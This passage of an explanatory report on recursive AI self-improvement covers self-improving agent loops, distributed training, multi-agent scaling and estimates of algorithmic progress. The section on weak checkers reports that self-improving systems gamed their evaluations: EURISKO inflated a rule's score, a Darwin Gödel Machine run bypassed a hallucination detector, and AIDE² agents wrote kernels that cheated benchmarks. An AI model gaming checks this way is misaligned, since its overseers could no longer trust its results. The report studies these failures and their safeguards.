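| Darwin Gödel Machine, SWE-bench | 39% | 50% | 1 |
| Hyperagents, predicting which papers a conference accepts | 0.0 | 0.71 | 5 |
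| Hyperagents, designing rewards for robots | 0.21 | 0.37 | 5 |
| AIDE², research tasks | 0.782 | 0.780 | 3 |

The 11-point difference for the Darwin Gödel Machine is encouraging, but the two runs had different costs. The run with the original improver gained 19 points for about $10,000, or roughly $530 a point. The other run cost $12,000 more, or about $1,100 for each additional point. With another $12,000, the cheaper run might have closed some of the gap, although its progress had already slowed.

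Part of the hyperagents' large lead in predicting paper acceptance came from fixing a formatting problem. The first agent scored zero because it didn't give its answers in the required format.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether skill at making improvements carries over to a new subject. They took improvers that had developed on the paper and robot tasks, stopped them from changing further, and gave them 50 rounds to produce a better agent for grading olympiad mathematics. The original improver usually achieved nothing, and improvers from a version of the Darwin Gödel Machine achieved little, but the hyperagents' improvers made large gains. The starting agent again scored zero because of its format, which may make the gains look larger than they are. Even so, this is probably the best evidence so far that a system can acquire a general skill at making improvements.

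It does not show acceleration, which would require each generation of improvers to outperform the last by enough to offset the rising difficulty of the work. Zhang and colleagues say they have not established this.

Srikanth and colleagues ran an "ignition test" comparing how well the self-improved agent and Weco's agent could improve research agents. The self-improved agent came close to its final grade after about 20 rounds and Weco's after about 40, but they ended level. Srikanth and colleagues consider the result inconclusive because they had only three runs of each. The self-improved agent had matched or beaten Weco's on all four outside benchmarks, but being better at research tasks had not clearly made it better at improving research agents.

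This gap between doing a task well and improving well also matters when choosing which agents to develop. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, covered in the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), judges an agent by how well all its descendants perform. *递归自我改进* (2026), another survey, published on Huxiu, reports that it scored 88.3 percent on SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench, while the Darwin Gödel Machine scored 86.7 percent, so the benefit was small in this case.

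### Weak checkers

R-Zero stalled because it had no reliable way to tell right answers from wrong ones. Other self-improvement loops have a similar weakness. If test scores are noisy, the system sometimes keeps a change that scored well by luck, and every later round builds on it. If the test has a loophole, a long enough search is likely to find it.

Self-improving programs have long found ways to raise their scores without getting better at their tasks. In 1981 the computer scientist Douglas Lenat built EURISKO, which invented and revised its own rules of thumb and scored them by their usefulness. One rule got nearly the highest score by adding its name to the discoveries of other rules, according to 虎嗅. When researchers used the Darwin Gödel Machine to reduce hallucinations (false statements that a model makes up), it sometimes bypassed the hallucination detector and left the statements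 unchanged, according to 卡皮巴拉在硅谷.

AIDE² guards against this with two scores. The agent sees a public score while it works, but the system uses a hidden score on separate data to choose which rewrites to keep. About a quarter of the rejected rewrites had beaten the current best version on the public score, so a system that used only the public score would have kept many changes that did not help.

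Cheating also fell during the AIDE² run, but remained common. Srikanth and colleagues had the agents write fast kernels, then used the kernels in real training runs. They counted a case as cheating if the kernel was faster in the isolated test but lost most of its advantage or crashed in real use. The rate was 55 percent with the original agent and 32 percent with the final agent.

Evaluating AI agents thoroughly is expensive. Testing one Darwin Gödel Machine agent on 60 SWE-bench tasks cost about $350, so the system first tried each agent on ten tasks and dropped those that could no longer edit code. According to 虎嗅 (Huxiu), the study RSI Tax found that checking accounted for 74.8 to 93.6 percent of the cost of self-improvement.

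A system called ELITE reads the code of several new versions and merges the compatible ideas, without testing each version on tasks. Its score on SWE-bench Pro rose from 60.0 to 85.6 percent, about a point below the Darwin Gödel Machine's, in roughly a ninth of the time that system took. This suggests that self-improvement loops could run much faster without losing much quality, although ELITE still needed ordinary tests at the end to show that it had worked.

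### A fixed underlying model

Even with a perfect checker, most of these loops would eventually stop producing gains, because they leave the language model itself unchanged. The Darwin Gödel Machine, AIDE² and the hyperagents edit only the code around the model, and Ord expects loops of this kind to run out of gains soon. The model's ideas for the next change also eventually stop getting better.

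Changing the model an agent runs on can improve its performance more than improving its code. On Polyglot, a benchmark with tasks in several programming languages, 80 rounds of the Darwin Gödel Machine raised the score of an agent running on OpenAI's o3-mini from 14.2 to 30.7 percent. When Zhang and colleagues ran the original agent on Claude 3.7 Sonnet instead, it scored 35.6 percent. Using the improved code with Claude 3.7 Sonnet raised this by only 1.2 points.

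A model's harness, the code around it, sometimes matters more than the model itself. In programming contests, the cheap model Gemini 3 Flash scored 1,858 with the final AIDE² code, while Anthropic's far more expensive Claude Fable 5 scored 1,796 with the original code. But in machine-learning competitions, the final code made no clear difference to Fable 5's results. How much a better harness helps seems to depend on the model's weaknesses, and some of the benefit may disappear when a better model arrives.

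A system could get past this limit by retraining its own model. Zhang and colleagues suggest having it rewrite its training script, but leave this for future work because training a model takes so much computing power. Retraining would also lengthen the generation time from about four hours, as in the Darwin Gödel Machine, to months for a leading model.

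## How machines share what they learn, and what sharing adds

AI systems can share what they have learned as weights, gradients, training data, or notes and code. These channels differ in the resources they require and in whether the receiver has to be a copy of the sender. Growth depends most on how much a group of systems gains from each extra member.

### Copying and averaging

Copying a model's weights passes on everything it has learned. A model with 10 billion weights takes up about 20 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. Copying a model partway through training takes longer, because the training program's running records must be copied too. *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024) describes training a model of this size over the internet. A machine that joined late needed 30 to 60 minutes to download the weights and records from another participant.

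Averaging can combine what models have learned from different data, whereas copying one model's weights to another overwrites what the receiver had learned. In ordinary large-scale training, each copy of the model processes its own batch of examples and computes a *gradient*, a list of how far and in which direction to move each weight. The copies average their gradients and all apply the result, so they stay identical and each benefits from data that only the others have processed.

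Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, sees this as a major advantage of digital models over brains. Averaging works because the copies are the same network, so each weight does the same job in all of them. No two brains have the same wiring, so one person's connection strengths would be useless in another's head. People have to talk instead, and Hinton estimates that a sentence carries about a hundred bits, while models with a trillion weights can exchange roughly a trillion bits. This comparison probably overstates the difference in knowledge shared, since much of what models exchange is redundant. One training run described below sent less than 1 percent of the usual data and still produced a decent model.

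Averaging after every batch requires very fast connections. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) gives the example of DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion weights. Over home connections that upload 60 megabits a second, each exchange of gradients would take about eight days and the whole training run about 5,000 years.

### Training across distant sites

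Phones pose a similar problem because their data may be private or take too long to upload. In *federated learning*, each phone trains a shared model on its owner's data and sends back only the change in the weights. The main method for training large models across distant sites is DiLoCo (short for "distributed low-communication"), which *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) traces to federated learning.

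In DiLoCo, every site starts with the same weights and trains alone for perhaps 500 steps. Each site then calculates how much its weights have changed, the sites average these changes, and a second optimiser treats the average as one large gradient. The sites therefore communicate once each round instead of after every step.

The sites' copies of the model drift apart between exchanges, which makes the average less useful. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) measured this with eight workers on slow connections of 100 megabits a second. When they exchanged updates every 100 steps, their chips were busy only 36 percent of the time. Exchanging every 1,000 steps raised this to 85 percent, but the model's perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose from 18.7 to 28.2.

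Google's latest version lets each site run at its own speed. A central program collects updates from whichever sites are ready and gives more weight to those that have processed more data. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that Google trained a model with 12 billion weights this way across four regions of the United States. In tests on Gemma 4 models, those trained with this method averaged 64.1 percent, against 64.4 percent for those trained conventionally. In a simulation with eight data centres, the method needed 0.84 gigabits a second of bandwidth instead of 198.

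Douillard also reports that, in a simulation with frequent hardware failures, the new method spent 88 percent of its time on useful work, compared with 27 percent for conventional training. The 27 percent seems to be for a system that stops whenever a chip fails. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) gives 58 percent for a conventional system that can keep running on its remaining chips, which is a fairer comparison.

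Smaller organisations have used related methods to train models over the public internet. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, let anyone with eight suitable chips join or leave their run. Participants trained for 20 minutes at a time, then spent about 70 seconds exchanging updates compressed more than 146-fold. To keep out cheats, a program checked whether a sample of the updates reduced the model's error. The finished model scored 67.1 percent on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, while Meta's LLaMA-2-70B scored 65.6 percent. But LLaMA-2-70B, which dates from 2023, still scored higher on five of the other six tests, perhaps because Meta trained it on almost twice as much data.

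In these runs every participant holds the whole model. Cruz, in *Orion-100B*, describes a run that instead split each copy of the model across 16 machines, so each machine needed only one chip. The run went at about 65 percent of the speed similar chips reach in a data centre.

| Run | Weights | Training data, in tokens (word fragments) | Chips at once | Share of time spent training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
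| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | up to 112 | 83–96% |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | about 160 | 94.5% |
| Orion-100B | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 48 | 82% |

Orion-100B was only a two-day trial. At its average speed of 9,000 tokens a second, it would have needed nearly four years to process as much data as Covenant-72B. Some evidence also suggests lower quality at this size. Import AI (2025) reports that a model with 107 billion weights reached a loss (prediction error) of 4.20 with a method called DiLoCoX, compared with 3.90 with full synchronisation.

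Epoch AI thinks that training over the internet is technically feasible at the scale of the leading models, but that developers who train this way are unlikely to gather enough chips this decade. By the end of 2025, their largest runs had used about a thousandth of the compute used to train the largest models. Big companies could use the same methods to link their own sites. In *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, Epoch AI sketches a 10-gigawatt training run across a dozen sites, but it expects developers to build multi-gigawatt data centres first.

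### Sharing between different designs

Averaging works only between copies of the same network. In *distillation*, a "student" model trains on the outputs of a "teacher", and the two can differ in size and design. If the student trains on the teacher's probabilities for every possible next word, it learns more from each example than it would from the right answer alone. Distillation requires running the teacher and training the student, and some ability is usually lost. Yudkowsky was right that differently designed AIs cannot simply swap their contents, but distillation can still transfer much of what one has learned to another.

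Robots have more to gain from pooling experience than chatbots do, because they cannot practise faster than real time. In 2016 Sergey Levine and colleagues at Google had between 6 and 14 robot arms practise picking up objects for two months, then trained one network on all of the roughly 800,000 attempts. A single arm would have needed at least a year. The Open X-Embodiment project (2023) pooled data from 22 robots. For laboratories with little data of their own, a model trained on this data succeeded about 50 percent more often than the methods the laboratories had developed for their own robots.

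Language models can pool attempts too. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own attempts at problems, and producing those attempts takes most of the computation. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a model with 32 billion weights whose attempts came from a worldwide network that anyone could join. More than 800 machines took part, according to Epoch AI. The connections in such a network can be slow, because attempts from a slightly outdated version of the model are still useful. But Prime Intellect, the company behind the run, trained the model's larger successor in a centralised setting. The company's *INTELLECT-3* describes this successor, which has more than 100 billion weights.

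AI agents can also exchange code, notes and experiment logs. The economist Phil Trammell thinks this could make automated researchers much easier to coordinate than people. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) points out that new copies can start with the same weights and background information, so they don't need years of education. Each copy still has to use inference compute to read what the others have written, and what it reads does not change its weights unless someone trains the model on it.

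### What a hundred copies are worth

When 100 copies of a model each compute a gradient from their own data, each result is the ideal gradient plus some random error. If the errors are independent, averaging the results reduces the typical error by a factor of √100, or 10, so 100 times the work makes the gradient only 10 times as accurate.

The savings in training time also run out as copies are added. In *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* (2018), Sam McCandlish, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that the number of training steps needed is roughly S = S_min(1 + B_c/B). Here B is the number of examples that all the copies together process per step, S_min is the number of steps needed with an unlimited batch, and B_c is the *critical batch size*. Training takes 11 times S_min at a tenth of the critical size, 2 times S_min at the critical size, and 1.1 times S_min at ten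 times the critical size. The first tenfold increase in copies therefore makes training 5.5 times as fast, and the second makes it only 1.8 times as fast again. After that, adding more copies could reduce the number of steps by at most about 9 percent.

The critical batch size grows as a model's error falls, so better models can make use of more copies. This matters for the largest runs. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* estimates that moving data starts to limit training at about 2 × 10^28 operations, and suggests that much larger batches might raise that threshold.

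DiLoCo uses compute less efficiently as sites are added. Epoch AI estimates that training across eight sites instead of one takes 1.5 times as much compute to reach the same performance. If every further eightfold increase multiplied the compute needed by 1.5 again, training across 10,000 sites would take about six times as much as training at one. The 10,000 sites would then achieve about as much as 1,700 sites with no efficiency loss, though this estimate extrapolates a long way from small experiments.

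Some people expect networks to do better than this, with each new member adding more value than the last. Under Metcalfe's law, named after Ethernet co-inventor Robert Metcalfe, a network's value is proportional to N^2, because N members can form N(N−1)/2 pairs. A network of 1,000 would therefore be worth 100 times as much as a network of 100.

In *Metcalfe's Law Is Wrong* (2006), Bob Briscoe, Andrew Odlyzko and Benjamin Tilly objected that the members of most of those pairs have little use for each other. Suppose a member's second most useful contact is worth half as much as the first, the third a third as much, and so on. The value to each member then grows roughly as log N, and the value of the whole network as N log N. A network of 1,000 members is worth only 15 times as much as a network of 100. They also pointed out that under Metcalfe's law two equal networks would double their combined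 value by merging, yet network operators have often refused to connect.

The N log N estimate seems more realistic, but it may still be too high for copies of one model, because copies tend to have the same ideas and make the same mistakes. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. He expects developers to eventually make AI teams more varied than human ones, but he thinks AI teams are much less varied today.

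### When teams of agents help

The benefit of adding agents to an AI team depends heavily on the task. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) reported that a lead agent with several helpers beat a single agent by 90 percent on the company's own research tests. But the teams typically used almost four times as many tokens as single agents, so some of the gain probably came from using more tokens.

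*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), by Yubin Kim and colleagues, compared 180 combinations of model, task and team structure, giving teams and single agents the same tools and token budgets. On financial analysis, which divides easily into parts, a team with a coordinator did 81 percent better than a single agent. On planning tasks where each step depended on the one before, every kind of team did 39 to 70 percent worse than a single agent. Agents that worked separately and never checked each other's work amplified errors about 17-fold, compared with about 4-fold for teams with a coordinator.

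Teams also helped little or did harm on tasks where a single agent already succeeded more than about 45 percent of the time. If that holds generally, teamwork will add less to a given task as models improve. But the result may partly reflect how developers built teams in 2025, when many relied on elaborate prompts. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* includes a prediction from that year that developers would start training agents to work together.

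Some AI research tasks can be done in parallel, while others must be done in sequence. A hundred agents can test a hundred settings at once, but an experiment that builds on an earlier result can't start until that result is available.

### From sharing to growth

The two network laws imply different growth curves. Let A be the number of AI researchers that a fixed stock of chips can run, and suppose that their research increases A. If each researcher contributes the same amount regardless of how many others there are, then dA/dt = kA and growth is exponential. If each researcher contributes in proportion to the number of others, as in Metcalfe's law, then dA/dt = kA^2 and growth is singular, meaning that A reaches infinity in finite time. The N log N law gives dA/dt = kA log A, which is faster than exponential but not singular. This corresponds to the case of weak spillovers between researchers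 in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*.

Kremer's study of human population is the best-known historical evidence for the A^2 version. Population's percentage growth rate had been roughly proportional to its size. Kremer explained this by assuming that each person has about the same chance of inventing something and that everyone can use each invention. More people then produce more inventions, which can feed more people. He also compared regions that rising seas had cut off from one another at the end of the last ice age. By about 1500, their levels of technology ranked in the same order as their populations, with Eurasia and Africa first, followed by the Americas, Australia and then Tasmania.

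This is suggestive, but there were only a few such regions and they differed in much besides population. The loop also stopped in the twentieth century, after running for a very long time, because one of its links changed. People in richer countries have fewer children, so the world's population growth rate has fallen since the 1960s, even though the population has more than doubled.

Trammell objects to the usual assumption in growth models that more researchers always help. The models often include a duplication penalty, so doubling the number of researchers less than doubles the rate of progress, but each doubling still raises that rate by the same percentage, without limit. Trammell argues that no number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over.

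He therefore adds a new quantity, *parallelization technology*, meaning the tools for dividing up research, coordinating it and combining the results. Effective research effort depends on whichever is scarcer, researchers or these tools. What happens after AI takes over the research depends on how fast the tools improve:

- If they improve at least as fast as the research workforce grows, the usual models still hold.
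- If they improve more slowly than that, but faster than technology as a whole, there is still an explosion but it develops more slowly.
- If they improve only fast enough to sustain exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it rise for ever.

This weakens a common argument for an intelligence explosion, that AI algorithms have historically improved faster than the research effort going into them. In Trammell's model, this faster improvement is necessary for an explosion with fixed inputs, but not sufficient. He thinks a shortage of researchers has usually been the tighter limit, so history contains little evidence about the other limit.

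Trammell proposes giving larger and larger teams of agents the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, for a fixed period. Researchers could measure the team size at which agents start to duplicate one another's work, and how that size changes with better coordination tools. Kim and colleagues' experiments are a step in this direction, but they tested teams on office tasks, web searches and planning rather than on AI research.

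### Links between research groups

Research groups also learn from each other, which could make the self-improvement loop stronger than it appears to any single group. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, models this loop with a reproduction number, like the one used for epidemics. For a single group, R = χa/σ, where a is how strongly better AI raises the productivity of later research, χ is the fraction of this gain that survives testing and makes it into the next system, and σ is how quickly further progress gets harder. Small improvements grow from one development cycle to the next if R is above 1 and fade if it is below 1.

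For several groups, Burtsev replaces R with a table of numbers that measure each group's effect on itself and on every other group. The network as a whole amplifies improvements if the table's largest eigenvalue, which is the network's growth factor per cycle, is above 1.

Suppose an improvement of size 1 at either of two laboratories leads to a further improvement of 0.8 at the same laboratory and 0.3 at the other. Without sharing, successive improvements shrink from 1 to 0.8 to 0.64. With sharing, the combined improvement at each step grows from 1 to 1.1 to 1.21, even though neither laboratory is above the threshold on its own.

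In one of Burtsev's simulations, three closely linked groups, all below the threshold, took 2.8 years to get from 50 to 80 percent of the model's capability ceiling. Three laboratories that were more secretive took 6.1 years, despite putting in 25 percent more research effort. Burtsev chose the strengths of the links for illustration, so these times are not forecasts. But the model suggests that measuring the loop inside one company could miss part of the feedback. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) similarly conclude that progress in one field of research can offset diminishing returns in another, in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*

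### One project or many

The 2008 debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky also had as a central question how easily improvements spread. Hanson expected AI to advance through many separate improvements, which projects would copy from one another or trade, so the whole industry would speed up together. Farming and manufacturing had spread this way, and their pioneers had never left everyone else permanently behind.

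Yudkowsky thought a single project could overtake the rest of the world combined. It would apply its improvements directly to its own AI, and rivals with different designs could make little use of them. He saw human evolution as a precedent, because better brains helped our ancestors but not chimpanzees.

So far, events fit Hanson's view better. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led the Epoch Capabilities Index with 166 points, just ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 with 164, according to Epoch AI. These companies cannot merge their models' weights, but methods spread through published papers, distillation and staff who change jobs.

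Yudkowsky's prediction was about AI that does most of the work of improving itself, so this does not refute it. Automation could also make methods spread less between companies. Trammell points out that AI researchers, unlike human ones, will presumably not be tempted to leave and start a competitor, so a company that automated its research might keep more of its discoveries to itself.

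## How fast AI algorithms have improved, and why

AI training became more efficient every year long before AI systems could do much of the research. People made those gains, which set the pace AI would have to beat but don't show what AI can do by itself. The reasons for that pace also affect whether AI's own improvements could compound.

### Measuring the yearly gain

Most estimates of algorithmic progress are based on existing models. Researchers collect each model's training compute, release date and performance, and fit an equation that predicts performance from compute and date. They then use the equation to calculate how much less compute is needed each year to reach the same performance.

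Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, fitted an equation of this kind to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. They measured performance by loss (prediction error) on standard texts, including Wikipedia articles. They started from the scaling law loss = a/N^x + b/D^y, where N is the number of weights and D is the amount of training data, and multiplied N and D by factors that grow exponentially with the date, so that each weight and each piece of data counts for more in later years. Training compute is about 6 × N × D, so the growth rates of the two factors add up to the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency. In their preferred version, the compute needed for a given loss halved every 8.4 months, so efficiency grew almost threefold a year.

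This estimate covers only pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. Post-training then teaches it to follow instructions and reason through problems. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, captured some of the effect of post-training by using METR's time horizon instead of loss. They compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members share nearly the same algorithms, and found that 1 percent more training compute lengthened the time horizon by about 0.45 percent.

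At that elasticity, a time horizon that doubles every seven months, or grows 3.3-fold a year, requires effective compute to grow about 14-fold a year. If physical compute grows fourfold a year, better algorithms have to supply the remaining factor of roughly 3.5. Whitfill and colleagues reached a matching estimate from the full data.

Anson Ho, first author on the 2024 study, now thinks progress is faster than the study found. In Epoch AI's newsletter in 2026, he gave a best guess of 10-fold a year for all of training, including post-training. Two studies from 2025 produced central estimates between 6-fold and 20-fold.

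A simpler measure is the time it takes to train a model as good as GPT-2. According to Cunningham and colleagues, better algorithms cut this time by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, an average factor of about 2.5 per year.

| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly gain in efficiency | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | about 3-fold | 1.8- to 6.3-fold (95% interval) |
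| Whitfill and colleagues | Pretraining and some post-training, 2019–2025 | 3.5-fold | 2- to 37-fold (95% interval) |
| Epoch AI | All training, best guess in 2026 | 10-fold | 2- to 50-fold (80% interval) |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Training time to match GPT-2, 2019–2026 | 2.5-fold | none given |

The ranges are wide because companies rarely publish how much compute they use, and a few odd data points can distort the result. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well, and used roughly a fifth of the training compute. If that monthly gain continued for a year, efficiency would improve by a factor of 5^12, or more than 200 million. The fitted equations also assume that every developer has equally good methods at any given date, which is clearly false. Parker Whitfill has argued that this assumption could bias the 2024 estimate in either direction, and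 that true progress might be as much as nine times slower.

The GPT-2 record is also hard to interpret, as a similar comparison shows. Andrej Karpathy's small model nanochat matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks and costs $73 to train, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (Byrnes, 2026) roughly splits this 600-fold fall into factors of 6 for cheaper hardware, 5 for better learning algorithms, 2.5 for running those algorithms more efficiently on the chips, and 8 for better data. Without the hardware, the gain is 100-fold, or 1.9-fold a year. Better learning algorithms alone account for a gain of only about 26 percent a year. These factors are guesses, but they show how much the estimated rate of progress depends on what counts as an algorithm. If the later GPT-2 runs used newer chips, some of the 700-fold fall may also come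 from better hardware.

### Exponential growth without a loop

Efficiency that grows by the same factor every year is growing exponentially. But companies also increased their inputs exponentially over the same period, with the training compute of notable models growing about fourfold a year. Because inputs were growing too, the steady growth in efficiency does not by itself show that earlier gains led to later ones.

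If each unit of research compute always adds the same amount to efficiency, however good the methods already are, the growth exponent p is 0 and there is no feedback. If research compute then triples every year, efficiency soon triples every year too, but only because the compute is growing. If research compute stops growing when efficiency reaches 1,000, efficiency gains about 1,100 every year after that, so it grows 2.1-fold in the first year, 1.5-fold in the second and 1.3-fold in the third.

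If research inputs were growing, a strong feedback loop, with p at 1 or higher, would have made the yearly factor rise over time. Ho and colleagues looked for such a rise by comparing progress before and after each year from 2016 to 2020. Progress was faster after every one of those years, but usually only slightly, and the difference was pronounced only for 2017. They had too little data to detect a modest acceleration. Anson Ho thinks progress may have sped up since post-training became important.

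The historical record shows little sign of self-sustaining acceleration, but most of it comes from years when AI contributed little to research. It also doesn't show how much research effort each doubling of efficiency took, which matters for whether a feedback loop in which AI does the research could sustain itself.

### Gains that grow with scale

Ho and colleagues estimated a 22,000-fold improvement by extrapolating their trend from 2014 to 2023, but cautioned that no pair of models in their data showed so large a gain. If the improvement came from thousands of small discoveries, a large AI workforce might speed up progress simply by making discoveries faster. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to trace the improvement to particular changes.

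They began with ablations, experiments that remove one improvement at a time. They took a small *transformer*, the network design behind today's language models, swapped in older versions of single components, such as the optimiser or the method for tracking word order, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. No single swap raised the compute needed by a factor of 2 or more.

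The gains also overlapped. Gundlach and colleagues compared the modern transformer with the LSTM, a leading design before the transformer appeared in 2017. Multiplying the separate gains predicted a 21.7-fold advantage, but the measured advantage was 7.9-fold. Combining gains from separate papers in this way will probably overestimate progress.

Since small models could not account for most of the 22,000-fold gain, Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers at a range of sizes. The loss, excluding the part that no model can remove, fell as compute to the power −0.067 for LSTMs and −0.093 for transformers. At equal loss, the transformer's compute advantage therefore grows as the LSTM's compute to the power 0.28, so it nearly doubles with every tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute. The transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach a fairly high loss and about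 one twenty-ninth to reach a lower one.

Most later improvements did not work this way. When Gundlach and colleagues put four older components back into the transformer at the same time, the exponent changed only from −0.093 to −0.089.

The other important change corrected how developers divide compute between model size and training data. Until 2022, the standard advice, named after the OpenAI researcher Jared Kaplan, was to spend most of any added compute on a bigger model. With ten times the compute, a developer would make the model 5.4 times as large and use 1.9 times as much data. A DeepMind study of a model named Chinchilla then showed that the two should grow about equally, by a factor of roughly 3.2 each. Following the old advice wastes little compute on small models but more and more as models grow.

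Extrapolated to the compute that developers used in 2023, the switch from LSTMs to transformers accounts for a 352-fold gain, the Chinchilla correction for 3.7-fold and everything else for 2.6-fold. The total is about 3,360-fold, which leaves a factor of 6.5 unexplained. The two scale-dependent changes make up 88 percent of the total on a logarithmic scale. (The often-quoted 91 percent comes from MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a summary of an earlier version that extrapolated to 2025.)

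Progress therefore appears much slower for small developers than for large ones. Gundlach and colleagues get a gain of only 76-fold at small scale from 2012 to 2023, or about 1.5-fold a year, even with generous allowances for better data and other changes they did not test. Cunningham and colleagues put their results at 1.5-fold a year for small models and 2.5-fold at the frontier, although the current version of the paper gives 2.1-fold for the frontier.

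These frontier figures are extrapolated from much smaller experiments. The largest transformer Gundlach and colleagues trained had 29 million weights, and the 2023 compute level is thousands of times higher than any they used. If the difference between the two powers were 25 percent smaller or larger, the total gain could be anywhere from 485-fold to 35,860-fold, though the two scale-dependent changes would still account for most of it.

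They may have understated the role of scale. They counted *mixture of experts*, a design that uses only part of the network for each word, as a fixed twofold gain. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies that found gains of 7-fold and 20-fold, both growing with compute.

Scale-dependence also makes the yearly rate of improvement depend on the baseline. Suppose developers discover nothing new and train the same mixture-of-experts transformer with more compute each year. Its efficiency would still grow by about 63 percent a year relative to an LSTM, because its lead widens with scale, but it would not grow relative to an ordinary transformer if the gain from mixture of experts really is fixed. Measured algorithmic progress can therefore continue steadily after a single discovery, as long as compute keeps growing.

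### If compute stopped growing

Forethought's calculations suggest that algorithmic progress would slow sharply without more training compute. Using an earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' results, Forethought calculates that efficiency doubled about every 7 months between 2017 and 2025 as compute grew, but would have doubled only about every 13 months if training runs had been fixed at 10^18 operations. Almost all of the progress at that fixed scale came from a single change, the switch to transformers, without which the doubling time would be far longer.

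If training budgets stopped growing, a transformer trained on today's largest budgets would keep its full lead over an LSTM, but the lead would stop widening, and further progress would need new discoveries.

History may be a poor guide to how many discoveries researchers would make if compute stopped growing, because they chose what to work on while it was growing fast. They had good reason to look for methods that help at larger scale and to neglect those that only help when compute is fixed. With fixed compute, they would presumably have looked for other methods, but nobody knows how much they would have found.

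Forethought suggests that each level of compute may open up a new pool of methods, so the pool at today's scale could be much richer or much poorer than earlier ones. A design that improved on the transformer as much as the transformer improved on the LSTM might bring a very large gain on existing chips. Because of this uncertainty, the past rate of improvement is weak evidence for or against a software intelligence explosion.

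Finding such a design might still take a lot of compute, because its value may not show up in small experiments. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) gives the example of multi-query attention, which saves memory. Researchers tested it in 2019 mainly on small models, where memory was not a problem, and its benefits only became obvious as models grew. On a model with 165 million weights, Josephson's team got a combined 3.5-fold gain from three methods that help at any size. They estimate that the transformer gives a 10- to 50-fold gain at large scale.

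Tom Davidson, who studies intelligence explosions, objected that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments. He noted that algorithmic progress had not slowed even though few developers can afford the largest runs. Josephson replied that the "small" experiments at leading companies now use dozens or hundreds of top chips. That reply seems fair, but it also weakens the case for a complete stall, because a leading company with a frozen stock of chips could still run many experiments of that size.

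### The case for data

Anson Ho wrote in the Epoch AI newsletter that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. This recent improvement is hard to explain by scale-dependence and is more likely due to better data.

Millidge (2025) argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that better data accounts for a large share of what forecasters call algorithmic progress. Qwen3, a Chinese model from 2025, performs far better than Meta's Llama 2 from 2023, although the two have nearly the same architecture and training setup. Llama 2 learned mostly from ordinary web pages, while Qwen3 learned from a larger dataset with a great deal of synthetic mathematics, code and question-answering material, which is much closer to the tasks in benchmarks.

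Spending on training data also supports this view. Scale AI and Surge AI, which supply such data, each had revenue of around $1 billion, and Millidge believes that most of it came from large AI companies. Millidge admits that this evidence is informal and proposes testing the view directly by training old and new model designs on old and new data, with the same compute, to see where the gains come from.

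Patel and Han (2026) ran a version of this test in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. They took one public training recipe and one public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained models on the combinations, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10^19 operations, six years of better data raised compute efficiency 12.0-fold, and six years of better recipes raised it 3.7-fold. With both upgrades together, efficiency grew 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years, well short of the 44-fold that multiplying the separate gains would give.

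This supports Millidge, at least for small models. Patel and Han think careful data selection may matter less for large models, which have the capacity to learn from lower-quality text too. They also point out that better recipes saved compute, and that many of them also made very large training runs possible.

Patel and Han's results are compatible with those of Gundlach and colleagues because the two teams measured different things. Gundlach and colleagues trained all their models on the same dataset and measured loss, so their experiments could not detect gains from better data. Patel and Han varied the data and measured benchmark scores, which improve when the training data resembles the test. Data quality is therefore unlikely to explain much of the 22,000-fold figure, which is also based on loss. It could explain much more of the faster estimates, which rely on benchmarks and time horizons.

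Some of the apparent gain from data comes from uncounted compute. DistilBERT, a small model that learned from the larger model BERT, kept 97 percent of BERT's performance with about 3 percent of the training compute. This apparent gain of more than 30-fold leaves out the compute used to train BERT. This method, called distillation, is very useful to developers who are catching up but does much less to improve the best models.

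### Whether data gains can compound

How far data-driven progress could compound depends on where the better data comes from. Most of the datasets Patel and Han tested were selected from the same huge collection of web pages. Better selection can get more out of that collection, but only up to a point.

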